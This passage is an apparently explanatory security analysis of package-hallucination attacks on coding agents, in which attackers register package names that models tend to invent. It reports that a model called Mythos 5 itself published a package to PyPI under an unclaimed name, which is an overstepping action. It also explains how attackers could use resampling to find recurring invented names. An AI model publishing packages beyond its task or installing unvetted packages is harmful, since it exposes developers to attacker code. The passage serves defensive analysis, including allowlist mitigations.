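An attacker can exploit hallucinations by registering software package names that models tend to invent. A coding agent that needs a library may write a plausible name that belongs to no real package and try to install it. Normally the installation fails and the agent looks for something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

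Mythos 5 carried out the second half of this attack, though it used an unclaimed name from an exercise document, not one a model had invented. Its package stayed on PyPI for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed it belonged to security companies that scan new packages, which would mean the intended victim never installed it. An attacker who relies on invented names would face the same scanners, and would need a coding agent to produce the name while the package was still available.

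The five tests give mixed results in such a case. The plan began as a hallucination, and the model would have invented the name even without any outside text in its context. However, the action serves the attacker. If PyPI removed the package, the agent would still invent the name, but the installation would fail harmlessly.

Resampling works worst on the nonexistent package names that are most dangerous. An attacker gains little from a name that a model produces once in ten thousand attempts, and would look for names that recur, which are the ones resampling would confirm. An attacker can also use resampling to find these names, by asking a model for code many times and noting which nonexistent packages keep appearing.

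This attack falls just outside the definition of plan corruption because the attacker altered neither the plan nor anything the agent had read when it wrote the plan. The attacker instead published a package that matched the model's false belief. If the installed package then returns text that leads the agent to add further steps, those steps are corrupted in the ordinary way.

The usual remedy for a hallucination is to check it against outside sources, but a simple check makes matters worse here because a search for the package finds it. The agent's software would have to check for a reason to trust the package, such as its presence on a developer-approved list like *Trident*'s list of vendors. Such a list makes the agent somewhat less convenient for the developer, since it can no longer install a useful new library without asking.
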